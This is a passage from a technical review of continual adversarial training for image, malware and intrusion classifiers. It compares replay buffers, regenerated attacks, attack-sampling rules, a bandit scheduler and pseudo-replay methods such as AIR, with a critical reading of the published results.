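2. Add a new output for each class under the new attack. On CIFAR-10, class 3 under the second new attack becomes output 3 + 2 × 10 = 23.
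3. Train the new outputs on the remaining examples and on stored averages from earlier attacks.
4. Store one feature average for each class under the new attack.

When the model classifies an image, only the last digit of the output number matters on CIFAR-10, so output 23 means class 3. The average stored for class j is

$$p_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k:\,y_k=j}\varphi(x_k)$$

where φ is the feature extractor and K is the number of examples per class. Replay treats each average as if it were the features of a real image and trains the last layer to give it the right label.

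Freezing the extractor keeps these averages valid. An image has the same features at stage 8 as at stage 2, so the average for cats under an early attack still marks where those cats lie. If the extractor kept learning, their features would shift and the average would become outdated. The drawback is that the last layer can use only features the network learned from PGD images. If a new attack gives cats and dogs the same features, no last layer can separate them.

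Wang, Ling and colleagues measured average accuracy over all the attacks seen so far. On CIFAR-10, the full system scored 0.853 after four very different attacks, one for each of four norms. Without the stored averages, it scored 0.785. Both versions trained on the same new examples, so the 0.068 difference is good evidence that the averages helped the model retain earlier defences. Preparing the feature space in the first stage, by leaving room between classes for later attacks, mattered even more. Without this step, the score was 0.718.

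Over a sequence of nine attacks, average accuracy fell from 0.945 to 0.782. Accuracy fell to 0.222 with a method that penalises changes to important weights, and the best competing method reached 0.753. A version with unlimited examples and a separate defence model for every attack stayed at 0.952, so the attacks were not too hard to resist in this test.

Forgetting may not explain all of the fall to 0.782. Average accuracy was 0.828 after eight attacks and 0.782 after nine. If accuracy on the first eight did not change, accuracy on the ninth would be 9 × 0.782 − 8 × 0.828, or about 0.41. The last drop could therefore come entirely from the model failing to learn the ninth attack from ten examples per class. Measuring backward transfer would separate the two causes.

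An average also discards how much the features vary. Wang, Wang and Qian store both the mean and the spread of the features, then draw new feature vectors from a bell-shaped distribution with those values. They use these vectors to train the part of their network that chooses which specialised layers process an image. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy over five attacks from 65.5% to 68.6%, again with a frozen feature extractor.

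Storing averages instead of examples saves little memory when images are this small. Ten examples per class for each of eight later attacks come to 800 CIFAR-10 images, or about 2.5 megabytes. Averages are more useful for large photographs, or when a defender is not allowed to keep the images.

### Attackers who do not know the defence

The attackers in *Continual Adversarial Defense* are grey-box. They know the target model's design and have its training data, but they do not know that a defence exists. Every attack in the experiments uses the undefended target model. Under this assumption, stored examples hardly go stale, because updating the defence never changes the attack.

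This might be realistic for attackers who prepare images against a public model and spread them widely, but it is much less so for an attacker who can query the defended system repeatedly. Such an attacker might try to make an altered image look clean to the small network that weighs the two models. The system would then rely mainly on the target model, which classified at most 0.2% of attacked images correctly in the ImageNet-100 tests. The small network is essential, because accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.958 to 0.559 without it.

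The system's average accuracy on four attacks it had not trained on also rose, from 0.719 to 0.770 after it adapted to four others, and levelled off at about 0.887 after thirty simulated ones. Wang, Ling and colleagues suggest that a defence could eventually need no further updates. But the four unseen attacks all belong to the same family as PGD, and none was tailored to the defence, so the levelling-off is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who studies it.

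### When the buffer itself is wrong

Replay retrains a network on whatever is in the buffer, including errors. *BBR-Net* (2026) tested the effect of such errors on a network that outlines structures in heart scans, by degrading the stored labels for the first task after the network had learned it and leaving the labels for the second task unchanged. The worse the stored labels were, the more the network forgot of the first task, while its performance on the second stayed the same or rose slightly. Testing only the second task would therefore not have revealed the forgetting.

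Ariffin and colleagues studied deliberate corruption in a network intrusion detector. They used CICIDS2017, a public dataset with about 1.1 million network traffic records after cleaning, and split its eight classes into four stages of two. The stages introduce new classes rather than new ways of altering old ones, and the "attacks" in the data are intrusions such as password guessing, not adversarial examples. The study therefore tests replay in general, not replay in adversarial training.

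Replay from a clean buffer nearly matched joint training, which reached 99.97% accuracy. Without replay, training on each stage in turn ended at 0.52%, almost exactly the share of test records in the last stage's two classes. Saving 1% of each class's training records raised accuracy to 99.49%, and saving 10% raised it to 99.94%.

They then changed the label of every stored record to a random wrong class. Even with the smallest buffer, accuracy fell to 0.53%, about the same as with no buffer. The paper's summary describes this as a collapse "at a 1% budget", where 1% is the size of the buffer, not the share of wrong labels. The study does not show how much damage a buffer with mostly correct labels would do.

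Ariffin and colleagues made a less noticeable change by adding a hidden pattern to some stored records and labelling them as harmless traffic. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but the detector learned to let through intrusions that carried the pattern. They report success rates of 95–100%, but they estimated these from differences in error counts instead of counting successes directly. Three of the nine estimates exceed 100%, and the highest is 220%. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so it is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is.

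An attacker can corrupt replay without changing the stored items. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) altered only which items a program replayed, within limits meant to satisfy routine checks. Forgetting increased in all four replay methods they tested, on four image datasets. The classifiers were not adversarially trained, but a defender who relies on stored attacks still needs to protect the selection program as well as the files, and should test old defences with examples kept outside the buffer.

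### Evidence from malware and intrusion detection

No published study appears to have tracked whether replaying stored adversarial examples preserves the defences of a deployed malware, spam or intrusion classifier. The closest evidence comes from experiments that run through past data in date order. This evidence is recent, and *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes itself as the first study of adversarial robustness in a malware detector that adapts to new samples by aligning their features with those of older ones.

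*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) found that detectors updated by continual-learning methods missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously caught. The paper notes that the AV-TEST Institute registers about 450,000 new malware samples a day, which makes retraining on everything a poor alternative. The study used unaltered malicious apps, so its result concerns forgetting in general.

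McFadden and colleagues came closest to testing whether classifiers forget an adversarial defence. Using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, they trained malware detectors on one year's apps and tested them on apps from later months. They also trained some detectors on 400 newly labelled apps each month. The table gives detection quality on unaltered apps (F1, which combines missed malware and false alarms) and the share of altered malware that escaped detection, both averaged over time.

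| Detector | F1 | Malware that escaped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9 |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2 |
| Adversarial training only | 29.5 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary updates | 47.9 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial training, then updates with fresh adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6 |

Ordinary updates kept the detector up to date but weakened its defence, and adding fresh adversarial examples to each update prevented nearly all the damage. The study did not include a test of replaying only the old examples, so it cannot show whether a buffer would have worked as well.

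The attacker in these tests used a fixed strategy learned at the beginning, so the lowest escape rates overstate how robust the detectors are. In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues trained a new strategy against the hardened detectors, and 9.9% of the malware escaped. They also hardened detectors using only half of the available code changes. Against these detectors, 8.7% of the malware escaped when the attacker was limited to the same half, and 91.3% escaped when the attacker could use all the changes.

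## Regenerating earlier attacks against the current model

A defender who can rerun an old attack does not need to store its results in a buffer. The training program runs the attack on the current model, trains on the altered images and discards them. These examples cannot go out of date, because the attack fits them to the model's weights just before each update. The malware detectors that stayed robust through monthly updates also trained on fresh adversarial examples each time.

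### What a rerun requires

Regenerated replay takes less memory than stored replay but more computation. Storing one attacked copy of every CIFAR-10 training image takes about 150 megabytes per attack, while regenerating the copies requires only the attack's code and the clean images, which all attacks share. However, regeneration requires running the full attack every time, and training on a stored image takes no more computation than training on an ordinary one.

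The stricter requirement is access to the attack itself. A published attack usually comes with code, but an attack found in use may leave only a few altered images. Dai and colleagues point out that the defender would then need a way to detect and reconstruct the attack. Otherwise the defender has to use stored examples, or feature averages if keeping the images is not allowed.

When earlier attacks can be rerun, Dai and colleagues consider forgetting a milder problem than it is in most continual learning. If the model forgets a defence, the defender still knows the attack and can train the model on it again.

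### Three rules for choosing the attack

Having several attacks available raises the question of which to run on each batch. Dai and colleagues compared three rules for fine-tuning, which here means briefly training an existing robust model after a new attack appears:

- **Newest attack only.** The program never reruns earlier attacks, so this rule measures forgetting without replay.
- **Worst known attack.** The program runs every known attack on every image and trains on whichever version causes the highest loss.
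- **Sampling by error.** The program picks one attack for each batch, and picks an attack more often if the model has been doing badly against it.

The sampling rule comes from Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. If eᵢ is the model's running error under attack i, the probability of choosing that attack is

$$p_i=\frac{e_i}{\sum_j e_j}$$

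Suppose the running errors are 0.6 under a new attack and 0.3 under an old one. The new attack then gets 0.6/0.9, or two thirds of the batches, and the old one gets a third. With 128 images per batch, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches, so about 261 would use the new attack and 130 the old. If the new attack's error falls to 0.45 while the other stays at 0.3, the split becomes 60 to 40. The program updates an attack's error only when it uses that attack, so keeping track requires no extra computation. (Dai and colleagues describe their version as using a running average of the loss instead of the error.)

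The rule allocates batches according to the model's error on each attack, regardless of whether training reduces that error. If the model could not learn to resist an attack, its error on that attack would stay high, and the rule would keep assigning most of the batches to it.

With K known attacks of ten steps each, the worst-attack rule needs roughly 10K + 1 gradient calculations per image, or 21 for two attacks and 41 for four. Sampling needs 11 regardless of the number of attacks. The measured times are close to these ratios. With two attacks, ten epochs took 3.99 hours under the worst-attack rule and 2.31 hours under sampling. With four, they took 7.90 and 2.37 hours.

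### How much of the first defence survived

Dai and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. Its accuracy was 51.44% under those attacks and 14.87% under StAdv, which shifts parts of the image. They then fine-tuned it for ten epochs to resist StAdv as well. The table compares the accuracy (%) of the three rules with that of joint training from scratch, all without the extra penalty they propose.

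| Training | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 31.14 | 55.88 | 43.51 | 29.01 | 2.77 |
| Worst known attack | 44.13 | 57.38 | 50.75 | 41.57 | 3.99 |
| Sampling by error | 44.75 | 54.20 | 49.48 | 39.69 | 2.31 |
| Joint, worst attack | 44.96 | 53.68 | 49.32 | 40.80 | 23.68 |
| Joint, random attack | 40.86 | 58.37 | 49.61 | 38.95 | 11.70 |
| Joint, both equally | 30.05 | 54.40 | 42.23 | 28.03 | 23.68 |

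Without replay, the network lost 20 points of its ℓ∞ accuracy. The best joint training reached 44.96%, so about 6 of those points seem unavoidable if this network is to resist both attacks. Both replay rules recovered nearly all of the other 14.

Joint training from scratch on both attacks equally left ℓ∞ accuracy at 30.05%, even lower than fine-tuning on StAdv alone. If this had been the only joint training run used for comparison, the whole loss in ℓ∞ accuracy would have looked like an unavoidable conflict between the two attacks.

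The ℓ∞ figures come from the full AutoAttack suite, so they avoid the problem with Cai and colleagues' mixed batches, which protected a network only against the attacks it was trained on. The StAdv figures are less reliable because they come from a 20-step version of the attack that the network trained on with ten steps.

The sampling rule's union accuracy must be nearer the 39.69% in the paper's appendix table than the 29.69% in the appendix text. The same network scored 39.01% on the union of four attacks, and adding attacks to a union cannot raise the score. The worst-attack rule therefore leads by about 2 points, not 12, and took 73% more time.

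### A defence that came back

Dai and colleagues then added ReColor, which changes a picture's colours, followed by an ℓ2 attack. The table gives accuracy (%) under the original ℓ∞ attack at each stage, and StAdv and union accuracy at the end.

| Rule | ℓ∞ after StAdv | ℓ∞ after ReColor | ℓ∞ after ℓ2 | StAdv at end | Union at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 31.14 | 25.27 | 44.93 | 18.06 | 15.78 |
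| Worst known attack | 44.13 | 44.10 | 44.21 | 58.13 | 41.48 |
| Sampling by error | 44.75 | 43.32 | 44.71 | 50.32 | 37.23 |

The rule with no replay finished slightly ahead of the other two on the first attack alone. Its ℓ∞ accuracy rose by almost 20 points during the last stage, although that stage used only ℓ2 attacks. The overlap between the two norms can't fully explain this rise, since a network of the same design trained only on ℓ2 attacks scored 28.41% under ℓ∞. The weights evidently retained something from the earlier ℓ∞ training that ten epochs of training on a related attack could restore.

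StAdv accuracy did not recover in this way. It fell from 55.88% to 12.77% when ReColor was introduced, which is lower than the original network scored without any StAdv training. Backward transfer, which averages over all the earlier attacks, gives a more sensible ranking of the rules: −17.5 points for the newest attack only, −3.9 for sampling and −2.0 for the worst attack.

The sampling rule performs worse as the list of attacks grows. Its StAdv accuracy fell from 54.20% to 52.45% and then 50.32% as the other attacks were added, while the worst-attack rule stayed between 57% and 58%. When Dai and colleagues started from ℓ2 attacks instead, accuracy under the sampling rule fell from 54.27% to 44.81%. One likely reason is that each attack gets a smaller share of the batches as the list grows, while the total time stays the same.

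### What an average conceals

Joint training on all four attacks is the clearest case of similar average accuracies hiding a gap in union accuracy. Training on all attacks equally gave an average accuracy of 54.50% and a union accuracy of 30.39%, while training on the worst attack gave 54.18% and 37.44%.

| Joint training | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColor | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks equally | 41.97 | 39.55 | 67.93 | 68.55 |
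| Worst attack | 41.69 | 52.30 | 65.10 | 57.62 |

The first network is 11 points better under ℓ2 and 13 points worse under StAdv. These differences nearly cancel in the average but not in union accuracy, where a high ℓ2 score can't make up for images the network misclassifies under StAdv.

Training on the worst attack targets union accuracy directly. If the model already resists three of the four attacks on an image, that image contributes to the loss mainly through the fourth, so training focuses on the failures that lower union accuracy. Training equally on all attacks gives just as much weight to those the model already resists fairly well.

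### Longer fine-tuning and starting again

Increasing fine-tuning from 10 to 25 epochs made little difference to union accuracy after the first update. With the worst-attack rule, accuracy rose from 41.57% to 41.98%, while the time rose from 3.99 to 9.93 hours. With sampling, accuracy fell from 39.69% to 39.43%.

The extra epochs helped sampling more when it had fallen behind. In the sequence that began with ℓ2, its union accuracy over three attacks rose from 28.96% to 32.54%. Without replay, more training tended to increase forgetting. In the sequence that began with ℓ∞, the final union accuracy of the newest-attack rule fell from 15.78% to 10.71%.

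Retraining from scratch at each of the four stages would take about 45 hours in total, even with one random attack per batch, compared with about 15 hours for the initial training and three updates with sampling. The slower worst-attack rule took 26 hours in total and ended at 41.48% union accuracy, 4 points above the best joint training.

That result depends on the starting attack. With ℓ2 first, the worst-attack rule ended at 36.02%, slightly below joint training. On ImageNette, the starting attack mattered much more. The final union accuracies (%) were:

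| First attack on ImageNette | Newest only | Sampling by error | Worst attack | Joint, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 50.29 | 50.55 | 54.19 | 55.31 |
| ℓ2 | 22.55 | 36.31 | 41.40 | 55.31 |

The ImageNette network that began with ℓ∞ already scored 61.32% under StAdv before it trained on that attack. It had little to forget, and sampling earlier attacks gained only a quarter of a point. The network that began with ℓ2 scored 10.65% under StAdv and 7.67% under ℓ∞. Replay helped it a great deal but still left it 14 points short of joint training. So a defender who can choose among several attacks may gain more from picking the right first one than from refining the replay rule, though Dai and colleagues leave open how to pick it.

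### Earlier work on conflicts between norms

Croce and Hein (2022) studied a narrower set of attacks, limited by the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image, so an attack under an ℓ1 limit can make large changes to a few pixels, whereas an ℓ∞ attack makes small changes almost everywhere.

Training on only ℓ1 or only ℓ∞ attacks can quickly damage a defence against the other. Croce and Hein fine-tuned one of the most ℓ∞-robust networks of the time on ℓ1 attacks alone for three epochs. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. They also tried fine-tuning on both attacks, choosing between them according to the network's error on each. This kept ℓ∞ accuracy at 54.3%, about 20 points higher than with ℓ1 attacks alone, but ℓ1 accuracy reached only 58.3%, about 12 points lower.

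They left out ℓ2 attacks because a linear classifier that resists ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets (12 and 8/255) also resists ℓ2 attacks at the usual budget of 0.5. If a linear classifier resists two changes to an image, it also resists any weighted average of them, and the averages of changes within the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets include every ℓ2 change of length up to about 0.61. Deep networks are not linear, but a ResNet-18 trained only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks still scored 68.1% under ℓ2 attacks, about the same as one trained by sampling from all three (68.0%).

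This reduces the computation needed for replay in a way that no sampling rule can, because an attack that others cover never needs a rerun. Training took 160 seconds per epoch, against 466 for training on the worst of three attacks, and both methods reached 42.2% union accuracy. The error weighting contributed little, since choosing between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at random gave the same union accuracy when the network started from ℓ∞, and was within a point when it started from ℓ2 or ℓ1.

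Sampling does not always preserve enough of the old defence. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that an ℓ∞ network lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness on training images after one epoch of ℓ1 training, and also after one epoch of Croce and Hein's method. Their remedy runs both attacks on every image and adds a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\max}+\frac{\lambda}{n_c}\sum_{i\in\gamma}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_\theta(x_i^{\infty})\,\|\,h_\theta(x_i^{1})\big)$$

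L_max is the higher of the losses on each image's two attacked versions, x^∞ and x^1. The set γ contains the n_c images in the batch that the model classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. For these images only, the extra term pulls the model's output under ℓ1 towards its output under ℓ∞. This targets union accuracy, which counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks.

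After one epoch, RAMP kept 14% more union robustness than Croce and Hein's method and 28% more than training on ℓ1 alone. Jiang and Singh report union accuracies of up to 53.3% for fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 51.2% for Croce and Hein's best network. The gain requires two attacks per image instead of one.

### Why training on one attack after another fails

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) went beyond three norms in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, using 21 attacks that included imitations of fog, snow and JPEG compression. They first fine-tuned an ℓ∞ network on eleven of these attacks in turn, for three epochs each. The resulting changes in accuracy added up to −35.5 points, so the network became less robust overall.

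Training on ℓ∞ attacks raised ℓ2 accuracy by 7.7 points, while training on ℓ2 attacks lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 10.5 points. Dai and colleagues saw ℓ∞ accuracy recover during ℓ2 training, but their ℓ∞ defence was already badly damaged when that training began, whereas this one was fresh. Apparently, ℓ2 training can improve an ℓ∞ defence that starts out weak, even though it weakens a strong one.

Wang and colleagues explain the failure by how far the weights move. Let R_avg be the average of the risks under an old and a new attack, and Δθ the change in the weights while training on the new one. They show that R_avg will not rise, to a second-order approximation, if

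$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

ψ is the angle between the gradients of the average risk and the new attack's risk, and it must be less than 90 degrees. λ_max is the largest curvature of the average risk. A short step in roughly the right direction lowers the average risk, but a long one may overshoot, and it overshoots sooner when ψ or λ_max is large. Training on one attack for several epochs moves the weights far in one direction. Switching attacks every batch should keep them closer to values that defend against both attacks.

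This is a plausible account of overshooting, but the condition does not prevent forgetting. In the model with two weights, the earlier risk is a² and the new risk is (a+b−1)². From the starting point (0,0), the formula allows a move of up to 1.08. Training on the new risk moves the weights by only 0.71 and lowers the average risk from 0.5 to 0.125, but it raises the earlier risk from 0 to 0.25. A large improvement under the new attack can outweigh damage to the old defence in the average risk, just as it can in average accuracy.

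### Choosing attacks with a bandit

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide coins between the machine that seems best and those not yet tried enough. Here each attack is a machine, and the payout is the improvement in robustness.

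The reward for attack v, R_v, has two parts. The first is the attack's own recent progress, which the program measures by how steeply the logarithm of its loss has been falling. The second is its effect on the losses for other attacks. When the program returns to attack k, it compares the current loss with the loss the last time it used k, and divides the change among the attacks used in between.

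For example, suppose the ℓ∞ loss rises from 0.8 to 1.0 over ten batches, four of which used a JPEG attack. The log change is log(0.8/1.0) = −0.223. If ℓ∞ has a weight of 1, the JPEG attack's share is 40% of this, or −0.089. This method is rough because it also assigns a share to a harmless attack used in the other six batches.

The program then gives each attack a score,

$$s_v=e^{\alpha R_v}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}}$$

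and chooses attacks with probability proportional to the score times a weight set by the user. N_v is the number of times the program has used attack v, so the second term favours attacks it has neglected. Wang and colleagues set α to 10. At that setting, the JPEG attack's −0.089 alone would cut its first term from 1 to 0.41. Sampling by error has no such brake and would keep choosing a harmful attack as long as the model did badly against it.

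They fine-tuned small networks for ten epochs on all 21 attacks. The table gives weighted average accuracy under attack (%). On the CIFAR datasets, the three norm attacks make up half the weight. The time is an average over the three datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.51 | 16.61 | 40.20 | 0 |
| Fixed cycle of attacks | 51.23 | 27.12 | 53.03 | 2,375 |
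| Random sampling | 51.41 | 27.53 | 55.91 | 2,387 |
| Sampling by error | 51.50 | 27.62 | 56.32 | 2,391 |
| Bandit | 51.79 | 27.99 | 57.76 | 2,408 |
| All attacks, averaged | 51.46 | 27.43 | 56.33 | 47,241 |
| All attacks, conflicts reduced | 52.07 | 28.14 | 57.58 | 47,824 |

The last method, PCGrad, computes a gradient for every attack and removes the parts that conflict. It was the most accurate on both CIFAR datasets, but it took about 13 hours, compared with 40 minutes for the bandit. Running every attack on every image is hard to justify with this many attacks, especially since simply averaging the results was no better than picking attacks by error.

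Among the methods that run one attack at a time, the choice of rule made little difference on CIFAR-10. The bandit beat random sampling by 0.38 points, about as much as either method varied between runs. Its 1.85-point advantage on SVHN is more convincing. Without the side-effect term, the bandit scored 51.42% on CIFAR-10 and 55.77% on SVHN, almost the same as random sampling, so that term seems to account for the gain.

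Wang and colleagues also compared the bandit with published results on MultiRobustBench, a benchmark for resistance to many attacks. Its robustness score was higher on one of four network designs and lower on the other three. On one of those three, it scored 61.05 against 63.54 but used less than a tenth of the computation.

None of these comparisons includes union accuracy, which matters more as the list of attacks grows. Ten epochs split evenly among 21 attacks give each less than half an epoch of training, and neglecting a single attack can greatly reduce union accuracy. With four attacks, Dai and colleagues found a 7-point difference in union accuracy between two networks whose average accuracies differed by a third of a point. The bandit's lead over random sampling on CIFAR-10 is also about a third of a point, so union accuracy could easily rank the two methods differently.

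## Preserving earlier behaviour without stored attacks

Both kinds of replay need either saved examples or code that can rerun the old attack. A defender may have neither, for example after taking over a classifier from a partner that cannot share its training data or attack code. The defender would then have only the current model, which resists the old attack, and examples of the new attack. Pseudo-replay uses that model's outputs in place of the missing examples. Other methods limit how much the weights change, or make the model less sensitive to attacks in general.

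### Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay

The main pseudo-replay method for successive attacks is Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), by Zhou and Hua. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the update. For each batch of pictures X altered by the new attack, the training program does the following:

1. Train the new model on X with the correct labels, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Make a noisy copy of each picture by adding random noise and then rotating, cropping, flipping or partly erasing it. Train the new model to give the same class probabilities as the old model on these copies.
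3. Blend each picture with another from the batch, and train the new model to match the old one on the blends too.
4. Penalise the new model if it gives different answers to an attacked picture and its noisy copy.

The noisy copies are the "isotropic" part, because the noise has no preferred direction. The blends are "anisotropic", because each picture moves towards another particular picture. In symbols,

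$$X^{\text{IR}}=\mathcal T(X+\sigma r),\qquad X^{\text{AR}}=\alpha X+(1-\alpha)X^{\text{shuffle}}$$

where r is Gaussian noise, σ sets its size, 𝒯 is the random rotation, cropping and so on, and α is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{AIR}}=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{SD}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_t(X^{\text{IR}})\,\|\,h_{t-1}(X^{\text{IR}})\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_{t-1}(X^{\text{AR}})\,\|\,h_t(X^{\text{AR}})\big)\Big]+\lambda_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}}$$

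$$L_{\text{reg}}=\tfrac12\sum_{d=1}^{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_t^{(d)}(X)\,\|\,h_t^{(d)}(X^{\text{IR}})\big)$$

Here h_{t−1} and h_t are the class probabilities of the old and new models, and the two λs set the weight of each term. The sum over d covers two passes through the network, each with a different random part switched off, so that the model cannot rely on a few features to give consistent answers.

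Zhou and Hua alter the pictures before comparing the two models because the original attacked pictures could produce conflicting training targets. For example, the new attack might make the old model classify a cat as a dog, which contradicts the label. Noise and cropping partly break up the attack's pattern. For the blends, they also tried running the old model on the two pictures separately and averaging its outputs, but errors in those outputs accumulated and training sometimes collapsed, so they run the old model on the blend itself.

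### When altered copies can replace old attacks

AIR never trains on old attacks, so it relies on the assumption that the neighbourhood of the new attack's pictures covers the old attack's pictures. Zhou and Hua argue that every adversarial version of a cat picture still looks like the original, so all the versions are neighbours. If the new model's outputs match the old model's throughout that neighbourhood, they should also match on the old attacks.

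Random changes imitate an attack poorly, so being close is not enough. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM shifts the output by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of input values. If the weights are all about the same size, random changes of ±ε shift the output by only about εm√n, because their effects mostly cancel out. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, the random shift is about 55 times smaller. A noisy copy will therefore seldom resemble an old attack's picture unless the new attack changes pictures in a similar way. FGSM and PGD are similar in this sense because both follow the gradient, but an attack that recolours the picture or shifts parts of it may not be.

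In the model with two weights, the earlier risk is a², the new risk is (a+b−1)², and the old model, at (0,0), outputs 0 for everything. If the altered copies behave like the old attack's pictures, matching the old model adds a² to the loss, and training ends at (0,1), where both risks are zero, as with replay. If the copies behave like the new attack's pictures, matching adds (a+b)², and training ends at (0.25,0.25). The earlier risk is then 0.0625, compared with 0.25 without protection, but only because the model has learned less about the new attack, for which the risk is 0.25 instead of zero.

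### AIR, weight penalties and distillation

The table shows Zhou and Hua's CIFAR-10 results for three two-stage sequences. Each cell gives accuracy (%) on the first task and then on the second.

| Method | PGD, then FGSM | PGD, then clean | Clean, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17.14 / 60.24 | 15.19 / 83.59 | 71.09 / 45.52 |
| Weight penalty | 24.44 / 45.18 | 30.25 / 61.70 | 69.38 / 41.46 |
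| Feature distillation | 24.18 / 46.71 | 28.27 / 80.59 | 67.31 / 42.76 |
| Frozen features | 42.51 / 44.54 | 45.54 / 75.02 | 40.04 / 30.90 |
| AIR | 43.00 / 52.26 | 41.21 / 77.02 | 75.53 / 45.14 |
| Joint training | 42.56 / 49.81 | 44.86 / 72.58 | 72.58 / 44.86 |

After training on PGD and then FGSM, AIR scored 43.00% under PGD and 52.26% under FGSM, slightly better than joint training on both. Its FGSM score was 8 points lower than the unprotected network's, but that network had probably overfitted to FGSM, so the difference may not reflect a real loss of robustness.

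The weight penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard continual-learning method from 2017, with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

F_i estimates how sharply the earlier loss rises when weight i changes. The program calculates it before the old data are discarded. In the two-weight example, F is 2 for a and 0 for b, so the penalty with λ = 1 is a². This equals the earlier risk, so EWC works perfectly. In a deep network, the estimate is reliable only near the old weights, and learning a new attack may require moving far from them.

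EWC worked well on MNIST, where it kept 94.77% accuracy under PGD after FGSM training, compared with 96.25% for AIR. On CIFAR-10, the unprotected network scored 25 points below joint training, and EWC recovered only about 7 of those points. It also scored lower than AIR under FGSM.

EWC did worse still on more varied attacks in tests by Wang, Ling and colleagues, which used ten examples per class. After three ℓ∞ attacks, its average accuracy was 0.670. When an ℓ2 attack followed, the average over all four fell to 0.237. If the model had kept its accuracy on the first three attacks and scored zero on the fourth, the average would still have been about 0.50, so it must have lost more than half of its accuracy on the first three.

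The feature distillation baseline trains the new model to produce features like the old model's on the new attack's images, without AIR's noisy copies or blends. It did about as badly as EWC on CIFAR-10 and much worse on MNIST, where it kept only 25.05% accuracy under PGD. The noisy copies and blends therefore seem to matter, although AIR also differs from this baseline in several other ways.

The frozen-features baseline, which trains only the last layer, most weakens the case for AIR. When training began with PGD, this baseline kept the PGD defence about as well as AIR in one sequence and 4 points better in the other. Features learned under PGD apparently need little change for the later tasks. When training began with clean images, the baseline reached 30.90% under PGD, while AIR reached 45.14%. AIR's main advantage may therefore be that it can still learn a new defence when the old features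 are inadequate.

A defender who keeps the old weights could also average them with the new ones. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages the weights of classifiers fine-tuned from one robust model for different norms, and adjusts the proportions to balance robustness across those norms. Averaging is quick, but it can only produce weights that lie between those of the models. In the two-weight example, the midpoint between the old model and the unprotected new one is (0.25,0.25), the same poor compromise as before.

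### How AIR can beat joint training

AIR beat joint training, which researchers often treat as an upper bound, on both tasks in three of the six two-stage CIFAR-10 sequences. Zhou and Hua suggest that earlier attacks prepare the classifier for later ones, especially when the attacks go from easy to difficult. That doesn't explain the result for PGD followed by FGSM, which goes from difficult to easy.

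A simpler explanation is that AIR used noisy copies, blends and a consistency penalty, while joint training did not. Each of these could make a network more robust even if there were nothing to forget. For instance, Wang and Ding's distillation from earlier copies of the network raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 4 points when the attack never changed. Joint training also minimises one particular combination of the two losses, which does not guarantee the highest accuracy on either task. A fairer baseline would be joint training with the same noisy copies, blends and penalty.

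The margins are also small, at 0.4 points under PGD and 2.5 under FGSM, and other figures in the same tables have oddities of that size. Zhou and Hua mention that AIR's performance can fluctuate and that one can pick a better model by monitoring training. If that means monitoring accuracy under the old attack, it requires access to that attack, which this defender does not have. The paper's main tables report results only for clean images, FGSM and PGD, so they do not show how AIR performs against a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

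A more serious gap is that these tables include no stored replay, so they cannot show whether AIR can replace a buffer or is only better than doing nothing. In the ablation by Wang, Ye and colleagues, a buffer alone raised accuracy under attack more than matching the previous model did, but the black-box tests used were lenient.

The sequences also have only two or three stages, and their tasks are closely related. Zhou and Hua's experiment with two PGD budgets is the hardest test of the neighbourhood assumption, because the larger budget allows images that the smaller one does not. When training ended with the smaller budget, AIR scored 29.09% against attacks with the larger one. It recovered about 18 of the 26 points between the unprotected network and joint training, whereas it closed the whole gap when training on PGD was followed by FGSM.

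Wang, Wang and Qian warn that AIR may fail when attacks differ greatly, which is plausible for the same reason. In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) object that AIR has worked only on short sequences. Their method, which also avoids a buffer, uses a second network to generate separate classifier weights for each task and penalises changes to the weights generated for earlier tasks. But the tasks in *SHIELD* introduce new classes rather than new attacks, so its results do not show whether a long sequence of attacks needs replay.

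### Bounding the gap between two attacks

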